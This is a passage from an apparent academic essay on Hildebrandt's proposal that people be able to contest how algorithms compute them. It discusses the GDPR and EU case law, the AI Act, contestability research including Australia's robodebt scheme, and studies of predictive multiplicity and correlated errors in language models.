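The GDPR's other relevant rules apply once a system is in use. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to know when a decision is automated, and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Article 22 gives them a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, for instance where a contract requires such a decision, but people can then generally demand human intervention, give their own view and contest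 the result. European data protection authorities have added that having an employee routinely approve the computer's output does not count as human involvement.

The EU Court of Justice has strengthened these rights since Hildebrandt wrote. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), a German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Applicants can therefore use Article 22 against the company that built the model, which matters because the bank may know little about how the model works.

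In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data, and that a complex formula was not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then weighs both sides' interests. The ruling partly answers Crawford, who expected calls for transparency to fail because companies guard their algorithms and few people would understand them.

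The court also suggested that a company might explain how different personal data would have changed the result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed such "counterfactual explanations", and Hildebrandt welcomed them but added that the model or its developers' conduct may be what needs to change. The bank could tell Ana that she would have got the loan if she had paid her bills on time last year, or if the bank had defined default as never repaying. Both statements are true, but the court's suggestion covers only the first, in which Ana is the one who has to change.

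A complete explanation does not make a decision lawful. Hildebrandt distinguishes explaining a decision, which means describing how it came about, from justifying it, which means giving reasons that the law accepts. A judge's breakfast might help explain a harsh sentence but could never justify it. If a program discriminates indirectly by race, explaining perfectly how it works does not make the discrimination any less illegal. Likewise, a court may not convict somebody because an accurate algorithm predicts guilt.

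The distinction protects defendants well but does much less for Ana. Hildebrandt accepts that a seller may refuse credit because of trivial facts, such as the time of day of the purchase, and justify the refusal by freedom of contract, provided it does not discriminate unlawfully or break another rule, such as one in consumer law. A bank could defend its choice of how to define default in the same way. Ana can demand an explanation and have a human review her file, but the reviewer may apply the same definition, and nothing in Articles 13 to 15 or 22 obliges the bank to try the other one.

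The Digital Omnibus could still change Article 22. The Commission proposed to amend it, but *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that the Council's first compromise text appeared to drop the amendment.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, entitles people to an explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even where a human took the decision. It covers most of the uses that the act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and software that steers pupils' learning. It, too, requires explanations of individual decisions without requiring an alternative. Because it depends on what counts as high-risk, it may have little effect until the rules for high-risk systems apply, and the timing of that is in some doubt. Those rules were due in August 2026, but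 the Commission suggested delaying them by up to 16 months, according to CADE Project's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules*. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave the amended AI rules its final approval in June.

### Reaching the design

Other parts of the AI Act come closer to what Hildebrandt wants. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their design choices and their assumptions about what the data measure. They must document the main choices, the reasons for them and what the system is meant to optimise. For a credit model, that record should include the definition of default. But Ana, unlike regulators, cannot demand the full file, and the developer does not have to build a rival model. The act therefore requires something like preregistration, but without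 the publicity that would let outsiders argue about the design.

People can partly test a model from the outside by acting together. A thousand applicants who pool their explanations might notice a pattern that one refused applicant couldn't see from a single score, such as the bank repeatedly turning down freelancers who always repay in the end. Article 80 of the GDPR helps by letting people authorise a non-profit organisation to bring complaints and court cases for them, although compensation claims depend on national law. Hildebrandt considers this crucial because few individuals have the time or knowledge to contest a model.

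Workers have already used data rights in this way. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, notes that Uber drivers used GDPR access requests to defend their rights at work. The article also reports a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the Commission's Omnibus proposal would weaken the data protection rights of every worker in the EU.

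## How fairness and accountability researchers received the idea

Researchers who study fairness and accountability in automated decisions have been readier to cite Hildebrandt's article than to take up its proposal. Some cite it for a single point, and others reached similar ideas through her earlier work or political theory. Much of their field concerns measuring unfairness, as in the dispute over the error rates of COMPAS. Hildebrandt set aside the debate over which measure is right because she was asking a question that comes before it. A bank could equalise its error rates between men and women without asking whether "default" should mean paying late or never repaying.

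### When fairness work entrenches a system

The legal scholar Jake Goldenfein gave the article its fullest response. *The Profiling Potential of Computer Vision and the Challenge of Computational Empiricism* (Goldenfein, 2019) examines software that infers what people are like from images of them. Developers have tried to detect personality, emotion and criminal tendencies in faces and movements. The ambition dates back at least to the 1870s, when Francis Galton blended photographs of convicts to find the typical criminal face, but the features he was looking for disappeared in the blend.

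Goldenfein thinks the claim to know a person has changed since then. Critics of credit scores complain that a score leaves out too much of a person. Developers of the newer systems can reply that they measure more than any human can see, and some argue that only computation can extract all the information in a face. A right to correct one's data helps a person whose record is wrong, but it helps much less against a company that claims to know her better than she knows herself, since the company can dismiss whatever she says about herself.

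Goldenfein supports reducing bias but worries about fairness work that does nothing else. When researchers expose bias in a company's system, the company fixes it, and the improved system spreads. The result could be "a fair, transparent, and non-prejudicial totalitarianism". Explanations carry a similar risk because they can limit which reasons count, and therefore the grounds on which people can object.

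This is more serious for some systems than others. Equal error rates would make software that guesses criminality from faces seem respectable, and nobody should want that. But if a phone fails to recognise its owner because she has dark skin, fixing it helps her. Exposing bias doesn't always lead to repair. In June 2020 IBM told the US Congress that it had stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, citing mass surveillance and racial profiling.

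Goldenfein welcomes agonistic machine learning as a limit on what companies can claim to know about people. Suppose a recruiter's software, trained on strangers' first impressions, analyzes a video of a candidate and rates her unreliable. A second model, trained on the opinions of people's former colleagues, rates her reliable. The recruiter may still prefer the first model, but can no longer present its rating as a discovery about her. Goldenfein adds that turning this idea into a legal duty still requires a good deal of legal, conceptual and technical work.

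Goldenfein's worry about fairness work also applies to agonistic machine learning, though he does not press the point. A company could appear open-minded by offering five rival models that predict criminality from faces, even though no such model should exist. The best reply is that Hildebrandt's comparison of designs can end in a decision to build nothing, though someone other than the seller needs the power to make that decision. Goldenfein also accepts that outright bans are sometimes appropriate.

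### Profiles and self-narratives

In *Smart Technologies and Our Sense of Self* (2019), the legal scholars Sylvie Delacroix and Michael Veale share Hildebrandt's fear that profiling could weaken the self. They respond mainly to her 2015 book *Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law* and cite her article only once, in passing, on letting people decide for themselves what a technology is for. Hildebrandt co-edited the volume containing their chapter and commented on a draft, so this is a friendly response.

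Her book proposed "counter-profiling", in which people analyse the organisations that profile them. Delacroix and Veale argue that it isn't enough for people to learn what a system has inferred about them, though they acknowledge that Hildebrandt had something broader in mind. They reason that a system may act before a person has anything to reflect on. For example, a home assistant might detect a father's rising anger and distract his child before he notices it. The evening would go better, but he would never have to ask what kind of parent he wants to be, and seeing his profile the next day wouldn't restore that chance to reflect. Amazon has patented a milder version, in which a voice assistant detects that a user sounds unwell and offers her a recipe for chicken soup.

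This is a conjecture about long-term effects, which the chapter does not measure. Delacroix and Veale suggest that such optimisation might eventually count as "social cruelty", a philosopher's category that also covers slavery and genocide. That goes too far, since the father can switch the assistant off.

Delacroix and Veale point out that a tool that predicts what would surprise people or change their minds still personalises their world. So does a second profile that a company offers as an alternative to the first. This is a good reason to keep Hildebrandt's right to reject computation alongside the right to a different computation. Delacroix and Veale would rather have designers judge a system partly by how many different uses people find for it.

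Greene and Shmueli (2020), in *Beyond Our Behavior*, reach similar ideas without drawing on the article. Of Hildebrandt's work, they cite only the 2015 book, for its identity-based definition of privacy, and they take idem and ipse directly from Ricoeur. They want recommender systems, such as those that suggest films or products, to aim for "narrative accuracy", meaning that both the data and the recommendations should fit the story a person tells about herself. A site might ask her what she meant by a click before treating it as a preference.

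They come closest to Hildebrandt in discussing how Facebook decided whether to send someone a notification. Its program learned by trial and error which choice earned more reward. The designers, not the users, had chosen the possible actions (send or drop), the facts that described each user, and the reward, which was activity on Facebook minus a penalty for each notification sent. An agonistic version might use a different reward, such as whether people say the next day that they were glad to get the notification.

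Greene and Shmueli would let people decide what their own data mean, while Hildebrandt holds that nobody has privileged access to their own identity. A man who gambles every night may sincerely describe himself as an occasional player. Greene and Shmueli therefore adopt a "reality constraint", which requires a self-narrative to fit the facts at least minimally. Someone still has to apply that constraint, and loan applicants have good reasons to flatter themselves, so the proposal suits film recommendations much better than lending.

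### Appealing a decision and disputing a design

Researchers on contestability, people's ability to challenge automated decisions, have studied what organisations expect such challenges to involve. In 2019 the Australian government consulted the public on a set of ethical principles for AI, including contestability. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed the responses in *Conceptualising Contestability*. Lyons read all 116 published submissions, selected the 65 that mentioned contesting, appeals or remedies, and sorted the relevant passages into themes. The submissions came from universities, public bodies, community groups, individuals and companies such as Microsoft.

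Submitters disagreed about whether contestability matters in itself or only as a means to ends such as accountability, but they largely agreed that it protects individuals from more powerful decision-makers. Most proposed familiar procedures, such as an internal review, an ombudsman or a court, and many insisted on a human reviewer. Some wanted people to be able to challenge a system's training data and rules, but only one, from Deakin University, considered that this might require new institutions. Lyons and colleagues warn that the sample includes few of the people whom automated decisions harm most.

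They cite Hildebrandt's article once, along with two other works, for the view that human review can uphold dignity. Human review is a small part of what she asks for, since a reviewer can apply the same definition of default as the computer.

Australia's "robodebt" scheme shows why an appeal may not be enough. For about four years, the government used an automated system to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. The system took yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, the system would assign her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, and treat her as having hidden income.

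If someone appeals a debt, a tribunal can look at their payslips and cancel it. Disputing the system's design means arguing that yearly income cannot show what anyone earned in a given fortnight, and winning that argument would help everyone with uneven earnings. Many people never contested their debts. Lyons and colleagues recount that others won appeals, some on grounds that applied to everyone, but the government kept using the system. It conceded that the scheme was unlawful and agreed to refunds only after a class action.

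Appeals can even protect a bad system. Lyons and colleagues quote the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, which found that American governments had pointed to their appeals processes "to resist oversight and reform". The best answer to this objection is a procedure that can shut the system down, as the class action did. Appeals bodies could also publish how often they overturn decisions and why, so that many successful appeals on the same ground would count as evidence against the system's design.

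Secrecy makes both kinds of challenge harder. In the workshop paper *Designing for Contestation*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) discuss teachers in Houston whose school district used a private company's statistical scores to end their contracts. The company treated its method as a trade secret, so the teachers could not check their scores. Lyons and colleagues describe the resulting lawsuit as a success on constitutional grounds, but the district settled after a judge ruled in 2017 that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial.

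Confidential disclosure to a court or regulator, as in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, answers part of the secrecy objection. People can also often dispute a model's design without seeing the company's code. A teacher could challenge the decision to measure her by her pupils' test scores, and an independent statistician with the same records could build a rival model. But the records may be confidential, and nobody can check a particular score without knowing how the company calculated it.

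More recent work treats contestation as something people do together and through several channels. For *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), Timothée Schmude and colleagues interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation, using a welfare allocation system as the example. They distinguish going to court from other channels, and individual from collective action. Robodebt supports the second distinction, since individual appeals corrected individual debts and a collective lawsuit ended the scheme.

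### Designing for disagreement

Designers in the Netherlands have tried to plan for challenges of both kinds. In *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024) drew on Mouffe's political theory to develop the "agonistic arena", a metaphor that presents public AI as a place where conflict is useful. They list Hildebrandt's article among earlier work on agonism, and credit a 2016 article of hers with the idea that people might demand to be computed differently or not at all.

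They turned the metaphor into a large illustrated diagram in which citizens can appeal individual decisions and help develop the software and the policy behind it. Officials have to respond to objections, and they search the accumulated appeals for patterns to pass on to developers and policymakers. Such a search might have exposed the averaging in robodebt early.

Eighteen professional designers then took part in five workshops. After a briefing on the diagram, they spent 33 to 55 minutes redesigning a system that Amsterdam had piloted to help find illegal holiday rentals. They produced ten concepts, and the researchers used these to derive a set of mechanisms for contesting decisions. The researchers also identified two rival metaphors, the Black Box and the Sovereign. Someone who pictures a black box will want to open it and explain its contents, but that explanation may still leave a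 citizen with nobody to argue with.

Every workshop used the diagram, so the study cannot measure how much it helped the designers. The participants were designers, not people the city had suspected of illegal letting, and their concepts remained sketches. Alfrink and colleagues preregistered the study and disclosed that they later narrowed its aim, which is more than Hildebrandt would require of academics.

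They also mention a common criticism of participation, that the people in charge set its terms and then treat it as an end in itself. A city could invite residents to a dozen workshops and change nothing. Requiring officials to respond helps a little, but they can respond by saying no. Many of the Australian submissions offered a better remedy. They wanted contestability to be enforceable by law, so that residents would have legal recourse when the city ignored them.

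In *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025) drew on Mouffe and Crawford to build an agonistic image generator. A user who asks for a picture of "a Founding Father" first sees competing interpretations of the phrase, with reasons, and has to choose one before getting any images. To find disputed subjects, the program searches Wikipedia and divides each page's number of edits by its number of editors. A high ratio suggests that a few people keep changing the page, perhaps because they disagree. A language model then writes interpretations meant to challenge what an average person would imagine.

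Twenty-nine people made collages using this program and three others. One simply produced images, one suggested more detailed prompts, and one silently rewrote prompts to make the people in the images more diverse. Users of the agonistic program said that an image they added had expanded their original intention 21 per cent of the time, compared with 3, 8 and 7 per cent for the others, respectively. They gave diversity as a reason for adding an image 48 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for users of the program that rewrote prompts.

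This is direct evidence that seeing rival interpretations can change what people choose. But the users were choosing pictures for themselves. When someone applies for a loan, the bank chooses the interpretation and the result affects her.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Researchers on model multiplicity study how models that perform equally well can give different answers about the same person. For example, two lending models that each misjudge 100 of 1,000 applicants are equally accurate, but they could agree about everybody, if they misjudge the same people, or disagree about 200, if they misjudge none of the same people.

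Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun measured such disagreement in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020). They start with the most accurate model of a given type, h₀, and consider the set S of all models of that type whose error rate is at most ε higher. For n people with records x₁ to xₙ, they define two quantities:

Discrepancy = the maximum, over all h in S, of (1/n) × the number of people for whom h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)

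Ambiguity = (1/n) × the number of people for whom at least one h in S gives h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)

Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if a developer switched to one other model of similar accuracy. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one such model. Marx and colleagues trained simple models on ProPublica's COMPAS data and compared the most accurate one with others that were up to 1 per cent less accurate. Discrepancy was 17 per cent and ambiguity was 44 per cent, so for nearly half the defendants, the prediction depended on which of these similarly accurate models was chosen.

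This supports Hildebrandt's claim that people can be computed in several defensible ways, and it adds numbers that her article lacks. But the study is narrower than her claim, because all the rival models were trained on the same records to predict new arrests and were included based on their accuracy. Such a study cannot measure the disagreements that would appear if someone changed the label or collected different data. It also doesn't address the first-person self.

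Competing language models may also be less different than they look. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has three wrong options, random errors would match only a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. An employer who screens CVs with two leading models might therefore reject a good candidate because both models made the same mistake, and take their agreement as confirmation that the rejection was right.

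Real alternatives are likely to need different data or a different goal, which raises the objection about cost. Adobe told the Australian government that even internal reviews could burden small businesses. Training a second model on existing records is often cheap, but collecting new labels is not, and letting a second model influence real decisions may cost more still. A sensible reply is to make the duty depend on the stakes. For example, a lender might apply its second model only to people it has refused. If it refuses 1,000 applicants and the second model would accept 80 of them, its staff have 80 files to read.

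No published system appears to meet Hildebrandt's full specification, which would let the people affected dispute how an organisation turns them into data and have an alternative taken into account in the decision. Some American lenders come fairly close with "second look" programmes, which reconsider refused applicants, sometimes under different criteria. But the lender decides whether to run such a programme and which criteria to use.
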